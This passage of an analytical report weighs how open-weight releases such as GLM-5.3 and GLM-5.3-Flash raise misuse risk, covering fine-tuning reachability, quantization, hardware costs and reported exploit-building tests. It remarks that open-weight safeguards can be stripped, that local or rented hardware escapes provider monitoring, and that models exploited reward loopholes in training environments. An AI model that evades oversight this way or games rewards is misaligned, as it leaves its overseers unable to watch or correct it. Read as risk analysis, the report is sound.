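where $\theta$ is the starting weights, $B$ the training budget, $A$ a training method from some allowed set, and $J$ the score on the task. It is the best score that someone can expect to reach from those weights with that budget. It also fits the simple model of who gains what from a release. There, $s(m,a)$ was the score that actor $a$ can get out of model $m$. If the actor can train the model, that score becomes the model's reachability under the actor's own budget and methods. For an actor with no budget it is just the released score, so two models with equal scores on a task are equally useful for it. The larger the budget, the less the released score says.

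A base model's potential also varies by task. After RL from one early snapshot, an OLMo model scored 97.5% on looking up invented facts but only 8.5% on arithmetic. One base model can therefore be better than another for some tasks and worse for others.

### The same training on Qwen and Llama

In 2025 two teams compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B with Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, base models of about the same size. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, 2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. Both models started out about equally bad at it. After 250 steps of identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

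Qwen's answers already showed habits such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that wasn't working, and Llama's mostly didn't. After initial training on examples of these habits, Llama caught up with Qwen. Examples with wrong final answers worked just as well, while examples filled with meaningless padding didn't help. The lack of these habits had held Llama back, and a score on Countdown doesn't measure them.

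*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found the same split in mathematics. Qwen improved substantially, while Llama barely improved, and on one test it got worse because it had learned to answer immediately and then repeat itself until it ran out of room. The team then trained Llama to predict another 220 billion tokens of text, heavy on mathematics and worked reasoning, after which RL brought it level with Qwen2.5 models of its size. The benefit of this extra training often appeared only after RL, not in standard tests of the base model.

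Part of Qwen's advantage in mathematics is probably an illusion. Several teams trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, the model's score on the MATH-500 test still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes Qwen's gains to contamination, the presence of test questions in its training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could fill in the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the newer Qwen3-8B. Contamination can't explain all the gains, since Mao and colleagues also got gains from random rewards on freshly generated problems. But it makes Countdown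 the more convincing of the two comparisons, because Countdown depends more on search than on remembered mathematics.

A follow-up, *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026), examined which problems improve by comparing 18 post-training runs on two small mathematical models. Sixteen were public RL runs by various groups. Runs that started from the same model largely fixed the same hard problems. Between the two starting models, the correlation in which hard problems were fixed was only 0.25, even though DeepSeek had made one of the models by training the other further. Two bases with the same average gain may therefore end up good at different things, which helps someone who can use both.

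Duan also tried to predict the gains before training. The best predictors that didn't involve a training run explained only 24% to 30% of the predictable variation. The gains from one existing fine-tuned version were a better predictor. This is a problem for a developer deciding whether to release a new base model, because the most informative evidence is a serious attempt to fine-tune it, and nobody outside the company can make one until the weights are released.

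### What makes a good base

Training data probably matters most, as the Llama experiments show directly. Gandhi and colleagues also brought Llama to the same level by training it further to predict text from mathematical web pages, which were chosen and rewritten to display the useful habits. The order of the data can matter too. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a two-billion-parameter model on the same pool of data. One version was trained on the better material last, and its final weights were an average of several late snapshots. It stayed ahead after both versions had received the same fine-tuning.

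Longer pretraining usually gives a better base model, but not always a better starting point for fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took snapshots of the one-billion-parameter OLMo-1B and trained each to follow instructions. Before this training, the snapshot pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored higher than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but afterwards it scored 2% to 3% lower on several tests. To find out why, the researchers added random noise to the weights of small models. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the same amount of noise damaged it. Fine-tuning also disturbs the weights, so a heavily pretrained model loses more of what it had learned.

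*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) traces this damage to the end of the first stage, when developers make each adjustment to the weights smaller. This leaves the model more easily harmed by small changes. Users can limit the damage by making smaller adjustments during fine-tuning, which preserved more of the original ability in the paper's tests on four one-billion-parameter models. Springer and colleagues warn that this can also leave the model less able to learn the new task.

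This problem may not affect the largest open models. It appeared in OLMo-1B at about 2,500 training tokens per parameter, but not in OLMo-7B at about 430. Thinking Machines' Inkling was trained on 45 trillion tokens, or about 46 for each of its 975 billion parameters. However, it uses only 41 billion parameters for any one token, which gives about 1,100 training tokens per parameter used. None of these experiments tested a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Small models are more likely to have the problem. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter, and models of that size are the ones an individual can afford to train.

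Some training settings affect how well a model adapts to fine-tuning without improving its scores beforehand. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) tested different strengths of *weight decay*, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. In a one-billion-parameter model with a long first stage of training, the default setting gave the best text prediction, but a setting three times as strong gave better results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. The largest model tested had four billion parameters, so it is unclear how much this matters at the scale of Inkling or GLM.

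Developers can publish the base model, the finished assistant, or both. RL needs some variety in a model's attempts, and post-training tends to reduce that variety, so people who plan heavy RL often prefer the base. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found large gains from RL on the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B but only marginal gains on the finished version, though the finished version had already been through RL. For simpler purposes, the choice may not matter. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose among fixed options instead of writing text. Results from the base and finished versions differed by at most 0.25 points.

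Larger base models generally give fine-tuning more to build on. In Gandhi and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-70B showed more of the useful habits than the three-billion-parameter Llama model, though it still rarely backtracked. But each training step costs more on a larger model, so someone with a small budget may get better results by thoroughly training a smaller one than by using one that barely fits on their hardware.

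### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 59 days later, in August. Z.ai says both models use the same base model and all of GLM-5.3's gains came from post-training. These scores are from Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3. They are percentages, except for the ExploitGym scores, which are the number of tasks solved out of 869.

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
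|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Long jobs on a computer's command line | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level questions | 54.7 | 62.5 |
| CyberGym | Triggering a known flaw | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench | Turning a known flaw into a working attack | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit | Building working attacks | 29 | 105 |
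| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Building working attacks | 39 | 130 |
| PostTrainBench | Training another model | 31.7 | 39.8 |

Outside evidence supports the direction of these results. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 ranks second on FrontierSWE, an independent software engineering test, where GLM-5.2 ranks fifth. Anthropic's tests also showed a gain in building attacks. General knowledge hardly changed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports a score of 91.7% for GLM-5.3 on the science test GPQA Diamond, compared with the 91.4% CAISI had measured for GLM-5.2. Better skills with little change in knowledge are what one would expect if post-training taught the model to use what it already knew.

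Z.ai built a large number of *environments*, simulated workplaces in which the model attempts a job. In one, the model had to find out why a training program had slowed down, fix it and prove that the results were unchanged. Z.ai couldn't write enough environments by hand, so AI agents built many of them and wrote software to grade the attempts. According to Baseten, a company that hosts models, Z.ai used a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected both an untouched task and an unfinished one. Z.ai also had to find and close loopholes that let the model earn rewards without doing the work.

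One reading of this case is that GLM-5.2 already had the potential, so anyone worried about GLM-5.3 should have worried in June, and another base with the same potential would add little. Another is that potential does little harm when almost nobody can afford to develop it, so publishing the finished result added a great deal.

Both can be right because reachability differs between actors. An actor with Z.ai's budget, staff and methods could bring either release to about the same level, so GLM-5.3 saved them perhaps two months of work. An actor who can't train such a model went from 24.4% to 54.4% on ExploitBench by downloading GLM-5.3. Most actors fall somewhere between, depending on how much the post-training cost.

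### Who could have paid for it

Z.ai hasn't published the cost. Its release post, quoted by GMI Cloud, describes about a month of scaling up the environments, the variety of tasks and the computing power. The training software had already been developed for earlier models.

The model's size gives a rough lower limit on the cost. Training every weight the usual way takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the software also stores the planned change to each one and some running averages. GLM's 753 billion weights therefore need 12 terabytes, or 86 of Nvidia's H200 cards. These come in servers of eight, and the 11 servers required would cost about $190,000 a month at an assumed $3 per card per hour. That pays only for holding the model during training. RL also needs many more cards to generate the attempts, and Z.ai must have paid for failed experiments. A well-funded criminal group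 or a state could manage this, but a hobbyist could not. The attacker that OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, with millions of dollars for computing, could probably afford the hardware too.

*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) takes fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Suppose one layer of a model is a table of 6,000 by 6,000 numbers. LoRA trains two smaller tables, 6,000 by 32 and 32 by 6,000, and adds their product to the original. This means training 384,000 numbers instead of 36 million, or about 1%. The frozen weights still have to fit in memory, but at one byte each, GLM's fit on a single eight-card server, with limited room left for training.

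Just running Inkling at full precision takes 2 terabytes of memory, but hosted services remove the need for a server. Thinking Machines runs one called Tinker, which trains open-weight models on the company's own hardware. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) points to ready-made examples of fine-tuning and RL on Tinker and describes a test in which Hugging Face used it to train Inkling itself. Tinker is a large part of how Thinking Machines markets Inkling. *Inkling* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company conceding that Inkling isn't the strongest model available and listing its availability on Tinker among the reasons it makes a good base.

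But this advantage comes from the service, and Tinker already offered Qwen and Llama models before Inkling existed. A second release adds the advantage only if the service didn't already offer a comparable model. Unlike the publisher of open weights, the operator of a hosted service also has a chance to see what customers train on and to close their accounts. That makes a hosted service a poor choice for anyone whose training data would reveal that they plan to misuse the model.

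Much of the know-how is public as well. Z.ai's RL software, slime, is open, and Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, calls it very popular. Lambert has also published his own RL recipe for command-line agents. For small models, even the first stage is now cheap. Luo and colleagues trained their best model from scratch for under $6,900 of computing and released the data and code. At the same cost per parameter and token, training Llama-3.2-3B on the 220 billion extra tokens that repaired it would cost less than $2,000. So at that size, a better base model saves an amount that many people could have afforded anyway.

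Z.ai has not released the training data specific to GLM-5.3, which would include the environments, and these may be the hardest part to copy. OpenAI's hacking puzzles did little to improve gpt-oss, while Z.ai's much larger and more varied collection more than doubled GLM's score on ExploitBench. The models and tests differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a good base and a capable training method aren't enough.

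Fine-tuning also takes less skill than it used to. PostTrainBench measures how well an AI agent can train another model without human help, and GLM-5.3 scored eight points higher than its predecessor. An agent that can build environments, run experiments and notice a broken grader replaces some of the engineers an outsider would otherwise have to hire. Judging by the scores so far, the effect is modest, but it grows with each release, even without a new base model.

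On balance, the evidence favours the second reading for nearly everyone. GLM-5.3 added a lot because its developer had already done the expensive post-training. If another developer had released a different base with GLM-5.2's scores and potential, few people could have got anything new out of it. The exception would be a base that responds much better to cheap training, as Qwen did compared with Llama. Nobody has published such a comparison for models of GLM's size.

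### Whether the base limits misuse

Among people who fine-tune a model for harm, a stronger base matters mainly to those who want a skill that released models lack. Someone who only wants the model to stop refusing doesn't need a better base, since users can remove the safeguards of any open-weight model. A fraudster who wants to imitate a particular bank's messages needs examples of that style, and old models already write fluently enough. Only a professional team or a richer actor could try to add a missing skill to a model of GLM's size. A skilled developer with one machine could try it on a small model, but that model may be too weak for the task even after good training.

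In cybersecurity, software can often check whether an attempt worked. A CyberGym task, for instance, asks for an input that triggers a known bug, and a monitoring program detects the resulting crash. A model can therefore practise thousands of times without anyone reading its attempts, which makes hacking well suited to RL. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise security tasks in controlled environments to improve at finding flaws. The model's skill at building attacks grew more than Z.ai had intended. This is the clearest case of post-training making an open model more dangerous, although Z.ai wanted a better programmer and a tool for defenders.

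Automatic checks cover only part of the job. CyberGym's developers also ran a search for new flaws that produced 759 crashes, and people reviewing them confirmed nine previously unknown flaws, according to noze, an Italian technology firm. In ExploitBench, models often pass a step by using a flaw other than the intended one. The worst-affected model did this in nearly two-thirds of cases. This makes the score harder to interpret but matters little to an attacker, who can use any flaw that works. A decent base for hacking has therefore been available for some time, and outsiders are more likely to be limited by a lack of practice tasks, computing power and people who can check the results.

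Biology lacks that kind of automatic check. Software can mark a question with a known answer, but it can't determine whether a laboratory procedure would work. Testing a procedure takes equipment, materials and often weeks, so trainers have to rely on question sets and expert judgement, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Since a model can't learn laboratory work by trial and error on a computer, the knowledge already in the base model may matter more in biology than in hacking. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) gives some support for this. Models first trained on more biological text gained more from later training, especially from RL and on unfamiliar kinds of problem. A second release with more biology in its training data could therefore be a better base even if its general scores were the same. But the paper used DNA and RNA tasks with answers that software could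 check, so its results are weak evidence about practical help in a laboratory.

The experiments with random rewards raise the possibility that training could bring out such knowledge without any checking, but so far the method is too erratic. One OLMo snapshot gained 26.8 points on average, but four of its eight runs accounted for most of the gain, and another snapshot lost 11.8 points on average. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds that random rewards help only when the training prompts are narrow and the base model already leans strongly towards the subject. Anyone who tried this in biology would also have to work out which runs had succeeded, which would require the reliable test they lacked.

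## Smaller and quantized versions that run on ordinary hardware

Most people who download a model want to run it rather than train it, and their first obstacle is memory. A second release that includes a version that fits on a cheaper machine can widen access even if its headline scores match the earlier model's.

### How much memory a model takes

A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, and eight bits make a byte. A model therefore needs about

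$$\text{memory in GB}=\frac{N\times b}{8}+\text{working memory}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions and $b$ is the number of bits per weight. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits. At that precision the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take 64 GB, twice what the best gaming card holds. At 4 bits they take 16 GB, which fits. A model with 320 billion parameters takes 640 GB at 16 bits and 160 GB at 4.

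Working memory mostly holds the *KV cache*, intermediate results that the model stores for every token it reads or writes so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI allows about 7 GB for a text of 8,000 tokens, plus 2 GB for other software. On Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB, that leaves room for a model with about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits. But some reasoning models average 20,000 tokens per answer, which takes about 16 GB of cache. By the same arithmetic, the largest model that fits would have about 25 billion parameters. An agent that works for hours can process far more text than that, so a model that fits on a card for a chat may not fit for a long task.

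Many of the largest open models are *mixture-of-experts* models. Their layers contain many blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version of GLM-5.3, has 288 experts. It uses eight at a time plus one that is always on, so each token uses only 18 billion of the model's 320 billion parameters. The next token may need different experts, so the computer has to keep all 320 billion available.

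The total number of parameters therefore determines how much memory a model needs, while the number in use largely determines its speed. To write a token, the processor has to read the active weights from memory, so

$$\text{tokens per second}\le\frac{\text{memory read per second}}{\text{size of the active weights}}$$

At 4 bits, an ordinary 320-billion-parameter model would have to read 160 GB for each token. With memory that delivers 100 GB a second, it would write less than one token a second. GLM-5.3-Flash reads only 9 GB per token, so the same memory would allow up to 11 tokens a second. Mixture-of-experts models therefore suit machines with plenty of fairly slow memory, which cost much less than servers full of graphics cards.

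### Quantization step by step

*Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits. For example, a simple 4-bit scheme can store the weights 0.12, −0.33, 0.70 and 0.04 as whole numbers from −7 to 7. The software divides the largest weight by 7 to get a step of 0.1, then divides every weight by that step and rounds to the nearest whole number. It stores the results, 1, −3, 7 and 0, along with the step. When someone runs the model, the inference engine (the software that loads the weights and produces the output) multiplies these numbers by the step to get 0.1, −0.3, 0.7 and 0.

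At 2 bits the same scheme has only −1, 0 and 1 to work with. The step becomes 0.7, and the weights come back as 0, 0, 0.7 and 0. Three of the four have vanished. In general the step is

$$\text{step}=\frac{M}{2^{b-1}-1}$$

where $M$ is the largest weight in the group, and rounding can move a weight by up to half a step. That is 0.4% of $M$ at 8 bits, 7% at 4 bits and 50% at 2 bits, so each further cut does more damage than the last.

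Real software improves on this by rounding weights in small groups, so that one unusually large weight spoils the rounding only for the others in its group. It also keeps the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. It can run sample text through the model to find which weights matter most, then round those more carefully. Atomic Chat's *How to Run GLM-5.3-Flash Locally* describes quantized versions that the company made this way from Z.ai's published weights.

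None of this requires training, so other people can do it soon after a release. Z.ai published GLM-5.3-Flash on 26 August 2026. Four days later, Morishige (2026) reported on versions from another outside group, Unsloth, in *I tested the practical boundary by running 320B GLM-5.3-Flash*. Morishige tested them on an Nvidia DGX Spark, a desktop computer with 128 GB of memory.

| Version | Size | Average bits per weight | On the 128 GB desktop |
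|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 642 GB | 16 | Does not fit |
| "4-bit" | about 200 GB | 5.0 | Does not fit |
| "3-bit" | 120 GB | 3.0 | Loads, with almost no memory to spare |
| "2-bit" | 109 GB | 2.7 | Runs |
| "1-bit" | 93 GB | 2.3 | Runs |

The averages are each file's size divided by the number of parameters, and they show that the labels are only approximate. The "1-bit" version uses more than two bits per weight, and the "4-bit" version takes 40 GB more than it would at exactly four bits per weight.

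### What a model loses with fewer bits

Even paying customers often get a quantized model. For example, the hosting company Featherless serves GLM-5.3-Flash at 8 bits. How far below 8 bits someone can go is an open question.

Morishige's 2-bit version did surprisingly well. It solved five programming tasks, passing all 49 tests, and fixed three planted bugs in a small program in 72 seconds. The 1-bit version fixed the same bugs in 84 seconds. When set to reason as long as possible, it failed one of the five programming tasks because it used all 16,384 of its allowed tokens before writing any code. On nine short tasks in Japanese, the 1-bit version scored eight and the 2-bit version six or seven, which mostly shows how noisy such small tests are.

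The 2-bit and 1-bit versions differed most clearly in tool use. When the surrounding software required a tool call, the 2-bit version made one, but the 1-bit version accepted the request and made none, without reporting an error. Both versions failed a test that required choosing among more than 40 tools. An attacker's agent depends on tools, so a fault like this could matter more than a few points on an exam.

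Morishige's desktop couldn't hold the original model, so the results show that a 2-bit version can be useful but not how much worse it is than the original. The tasks were also short. The bug-fixing agent needed only five or six rounds, and the longest conversation reached about 11,000 tokens.

Quantization should lower success rates more on long tasks than on short ones. If a model takes the right step 99.9% of the time and quantization lowers this to 99.5%, its chance of completing ten steps without a mistake falls from 99% to 95%. Over 500 steps, it falls from 61% to 8%. Real agents correct many of their mistakes, so the actual drop is smaller. People who make quantized versions often check them by comparing their next-token predictions with the original's on sample text, but a difference that looks negligible on that test may be enough to make a long attack fail.

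Slow hardware causes a separate loss, because it can put a published score out of practical reach for someone whose machine can run the model. With reasoning set to its maximum, Morishige's desktop took 29 minutes to complete ten Japanese tasks. At the lowest setting it took 98 seconds and scored no worse. But Z.ai allowed the model up to 163,840 tokens per answer when measuring its score on Humanity's Last Exam. At the desktop's speed of 17.7 tokens a second, one answer of that length would take more than two and a half hours.

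### Distillation into a smaller model

Quantization keeps every parameter but stores it less precisely, while *distillation* produces a model with fewer parameters. A large model, the teacher, writes answers to many questions, usually with its reasoning, and a developer trains a smaller model, the student, to write similar answers.

DeepSeek did this with its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI's data show the effect on GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B had scored 47%. DeepSeek's version of it, trained on R1's answers, scored 62% and needed no more memory. In May 2025 DeepSeek distilled a newer R1 into a model with only eight billion parameters, which scored 61%. At 4 bits per parameter, the memory needed for the weights of a model that scored about that well had fallen from 16 GB to 4 GB in four months.

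Outsiders can distil models too. A team led from Stanford trained Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 worked answers from one of Google's closed models, and the result, s1-32B, scored 59.6%. Better small models can therefore appear without another large open release. But distilling takes more than quantizing does, because someone has to collect good answers, pay for training and start from a capable small model. The distilled model also learns mainly what those answers cover.

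### How far a gaming card trails the frontier

Epoch AI has estimated how long it takes for models that run on a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 to match frontier performance. It calculated the largest model that would fit on the card at 4 bits, which was 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the later RTX 5090. It then found the best open models below each limit, fitted a straight trend line to their scores over time, and fitted another to the scores of the best models of any kind. The lag is the average distance between the two lines.

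The result was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro (a broad test of knowledge and reasoning) and 6.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. On LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, it was 12.4 months. The data end in August 2025.

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B is a likely example in Epoch's data. It matched DeepSeek's eight-billion-parameter model on GPQA Diamond, at 61%, but scored only 52% on MMLU-Pro, against DeepSeek's 74%. Judging by GPQA alone, one would conclude that the same ability now fits in half the memory.

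Epoch AI allowed only 8,000 tokens of text, which makes the lag look shorter than it is for long tasks. But it also counted only models that fit entirely on the graphics card. Mixture-of-experts models can run at a tolerable speed with most of their weights in the computer's ordinary memory, and counting them would shorten the estimated lag.

Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that the best open models of any size had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Most of those open models need a server, so the models that run on a gaming card must be at least that far behind. Small models have kept improving, though. A speaker at AI Engineer (2026) recalled that GLM-4.5-Air had needed four RTX 3090 cards, while newer and more capable models ran on one. For agents on a 24 GB card, the hardware guide The AI Bench recommends Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion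 parameters and uses three billion at a time.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that anything the frontier models can do is likely to be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year". That goes further than the data, because the estimate covers only general benchmarks and user votes. Models that tie on those can differ widely in hacking ability, as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 did.

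### GLM-5.3-Flash

GLM-5.3-Flash is a good test of what a smaller version adds, because it came out only ten weeks after GLM-5.2. The index scores and costs per task below are from Artificial Analysis, and the DeepSWE scores are Z.ai's own.

| | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 753 billion | 753 billion | 320 billion |
| In use for each token | 40 billion | 40 billion | 18 billion |
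| Weights at exactly 4 bits | 377 GB | 377 GB | 160 GB |
| Intelligence Index | 53 | 60 | 57 |
| Cost per index task | $0.44 | $0.68 | $0.09 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2% | 66.9% | 63.4% |

Flash beats the earlier model on both measures with less than half the memory and about a fifth of the cost. It also accepts images and video, which GLM-5.2 doesn't. Its index score matches that of Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model that costs $2.03 per task.

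Despite its name, the Flash model is too large for a gaming card. It is about ten times the size of Z.ai's earlier GLM-4.7-Flash, and the hosting company Yotta Labs (2026) says that serving it commercially takes at least eight graphics cards. jyn's *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (2026) estimates that hardware for running it at home costs $5,000 to $15,000. A machine like Morishige's is near the bottom of that range. A Mac with 256 GB of memory, which starts at about $9,500, can hold the 4-bit version.

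Part of the saving comes from Flash's design, in which the memory needed by 34 of the 45 layers doesn't grow with the length of the text. According to Z.ai, this makes the KV cache less than a quarter the size of GLM-5.3's. Morishige could therefore fit 109 GB of weights into the desktop and still leave room for long documents. When the desktop handled eight requests at once, it generated 64 tokens a second in total.

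The most direct evidence on misuse comes from Anthropic. Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that Fasano and colleagues gave Flash a known bug in Chrome, and that Flash built a working chain of exploits. This took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. The computing would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

That single success shows that a model of this size can do the job, but not how often. The attack also started from a known bug, so it mainly threatens people who haven't updated their browsers. The more alarming result came from the full GLM-5.3, which doesn't fit on a desktop. In another session, which took less than an hour of the researcher's time, it found several unknown bugs in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

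The Chrome result may not apply to a 2-bit copy run at home, which may make more mistakes over eight hours of work. jyn expects Flash to score the same as GLM-5.3 on hacking benchmarks or slightly lower. That is a plausible guess, but jyn concedes that no figures existed for Flash and that versions with their safeguards removed might do worse.

### What the developer's small version adds

Anyone could already quantize GLM-5.2, and people did. A commenter in TechTechTech's *GLM-5.2*, an online discussion, ran a 4-bit version at home at about six tokens a second, on a machine with two RTX 3090 cards and 512 GB of ordinary memory. The machine cost $2,400, but the owner bought the parts before prices rose sharply. Quantizing further saves memory, but a model of that size still won't fit on an ordinary desktop. Intelligibberish's *Open-Weight LLM Showdown Week 6* (2026) puts GLM-5, which is nearly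 the same size, at about 300 GB at 2 bits, and calls running it this way "a proof of concept".

Compared with that, Flash runs about three times as fast for a home user, needs much less memory, and scores better. Nobody could have achieved this by compressing GLM-5.2, because Flash has a different internal design and Z.ai had to train it. This is an access effect for people whose machines couldn't hold GLM-5.2, and a performance effect for the hobbyist with 512 GB of memory, who could already run it.

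DeepSeek's V4-Flash, which was already out, is another baseline besides GLM-5.2. It has 284 billion parameters, so at the same 2.7 bits per weight it would take about 97 GB and fit on the same desktop. For someone with that desktop, GLM-5.3-Flash adds risk only to the extent that it outperforms V4-Flash on the harmful task. Anthropic's session with GLM-5.3-Flash doesn't measure that difference, and a comparison with GLM-5.2 would probably exaggerate it.

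For someone with a single gaming card, Flash adds almost nothing directly. It might still serve as a teacher for a model that fits on the card, but GLM-5.2 and several other models could already do that.

### Renting against running locally

A person without the hardware can pay to use someone else's, and this has become much cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined benchmark results with the lowest available prices from April 2024 to late 2025. They found that the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. On GPQA Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

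For most attackers, saving money is a poor reason to run a model at home. Artificial Analysis measured about 50 tokens a second from hosted copies of Flash, nearly three times the speed of Morishige's desktop. If Anthropic's eight-hour session ran at the hosted speed, the desktop would need almost a day for it. jyn prices such a machine at $6,000, which would pay for about 290 hosted sessions at $20.40 each, and a customer could run many of them at once. The desktop would need most of a year to run that many, even if its lower precision didn't make the results worse.

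Running a model on a desktop gives its user privacy. thenote.app's *China's new open-source model* notes that providers of services such as ChatGPT can detect abuse and ban abusers, while someone with a local model can build tools for phishing and fraud unobserved. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, considers this privacy the main change. He argues that private agents could transform the criminal economy by helping with many tasks, from breaking into a network to spreading through it, and that most of that economy isn't held back by a single hard task.

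An attacker can also rent a server and load the weights onto it, which weakens the case that small versions matter for privacy. The company that owns the server knows who is paying but doesn't ordinarily read what the model writes. At $3 per card per hour, the rate assumed earlier for training, a server with eight H200 cards costs $24 an hour and can run the full GLM-5.3 at 8 bits. Vonk similarly writes that the barrier to using this model has dropped from an access programme for vetted defenders to "a rental bill".

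Someone who owns the machine doesn't depend on any outside party, so there is no account to close and no payment record for investigators to follow. That matters most to people who expect someone to look for them or who can't easily rent, such as a criminal under investigation or a group under sanctions. Owning also helps anyone who wants to keep a model running for months. Renting the eight-card server continuously would cost about $17,000 a month, more than the price of the most expensive machine in jyn's range. The server does much more work in that time, but an attacker searching published source code for flaws may be in no hurry.

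Running a model locally has the same advantages for people with good reasons to keep their data private. A hospital can analyse patient records without sending them to anyone, and a company can search its unpublished code for weaknesses. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the capabilities they measured in GLM-5.3 can also help defenders. Defenders who can't send code to an outside service gain the most from a good small version.

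### Which harms a smaller model is enough for

Small models have long been good enough for fraud and phishing, where the sender loses almost nothing if a message is unconvincing. Someone with a gaming graphics card could already use one for this before Flash or the latest Qwen existed, so another small model of the same quality adds little. A new model does add something if it can do a part of the job that earlier small models couldn't, such as holding a long conversation with a victim or reading the screenshots the victim sends.

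Hacking tasks vary widely in difficulty. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (June 2026) reported that GLM-5.2 had raised fears of cheaper automated and personalised attacks, and thenote.app's summary adds that the exploits AI had produced so far might not be very sophisticated. Much of that work involves known flaws and repeated attempts, so a somewhat weaker model that is always available may be good enough. Building a full browser exploit takes a more capable model. GLM-5.2 completed none of the 100 tasks in Anthropic's second test, while Flash, which Z.ai released ten weeks later, completed its Chrome chain. For tasks near the limit of what these models can do, a new small version can give many people their first realistic chance of success.

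The strongest models are still the best at finding unknown flaws in well-defended software. People who want to do that have good reason to rent a server for the full model, so a desktop version matters less to them. A desktop version probably also matters less for biological weapons, because a model has to store facts in its parameters, and small models tend to contain less specialised knowledge. Anyone trying to make such a weapon would also need a laboratory, which costs far more than renting a server.

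How long the advantage lasts matters too. If small models regularly catch up with the frontier, one developer's small version mainly makes a capability available sooner than the next developer's would have. A three-month head start could be serious if defenders need six months to fix a flaw, but harmless if they have already fixed it. jyn and Lawfare both conclude that governments and companies should spend the time repairing software. Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants policy to assume that everyone will have a Mythos-level model on their desk. Even if everyone eventually does, each month of delay gives defenders more time to install fixes.

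## Inference engines, agent software and documentation

A model that fits on someone's machine still needs an inference engine that supports it. People mostly use llama.cpp on laptops and desktops, while vLLM and SGLang are built to serve many users at once from data-centre graphics cards. If a second release works well in these engines and the earlier model doesn't, people can do more with the second, even if their benchmark scores are the same.

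### What an engine has to get right

An engine needs code for each model's *architecture*, the arrangement of layers and calculations that use the weights. When Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026, the newest packaged version of llama.cpp lacked that code. Trying to load the model produced the message "unknown model architecture", according to a note in llama.cpp's development log.

The engine also has to lay out a conversation the way the developer did in post-training, with special markers showing where each message starts and who wrote it. A small program called a *chat template* usually does this. V4 came with Python scripts but no standard template, according to DeepSeek's notes, which Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-GGUF* reproduces. Other people therefore had to write one. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4* describes a template that dropped the model's reasoning from earlier tool calls. Unsloth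 put the reasoning back and checked its corrected template on more than 4,000 conversations.

To run a program or open a web page, a model has to write a request in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs. A parser in the engine finds this request in the model's text, and the harness, the software around the model, carries it out and returns the result. If the parser doesn't recognise the format, the tool doesn't run, and an agent that depends on tools can't continue.

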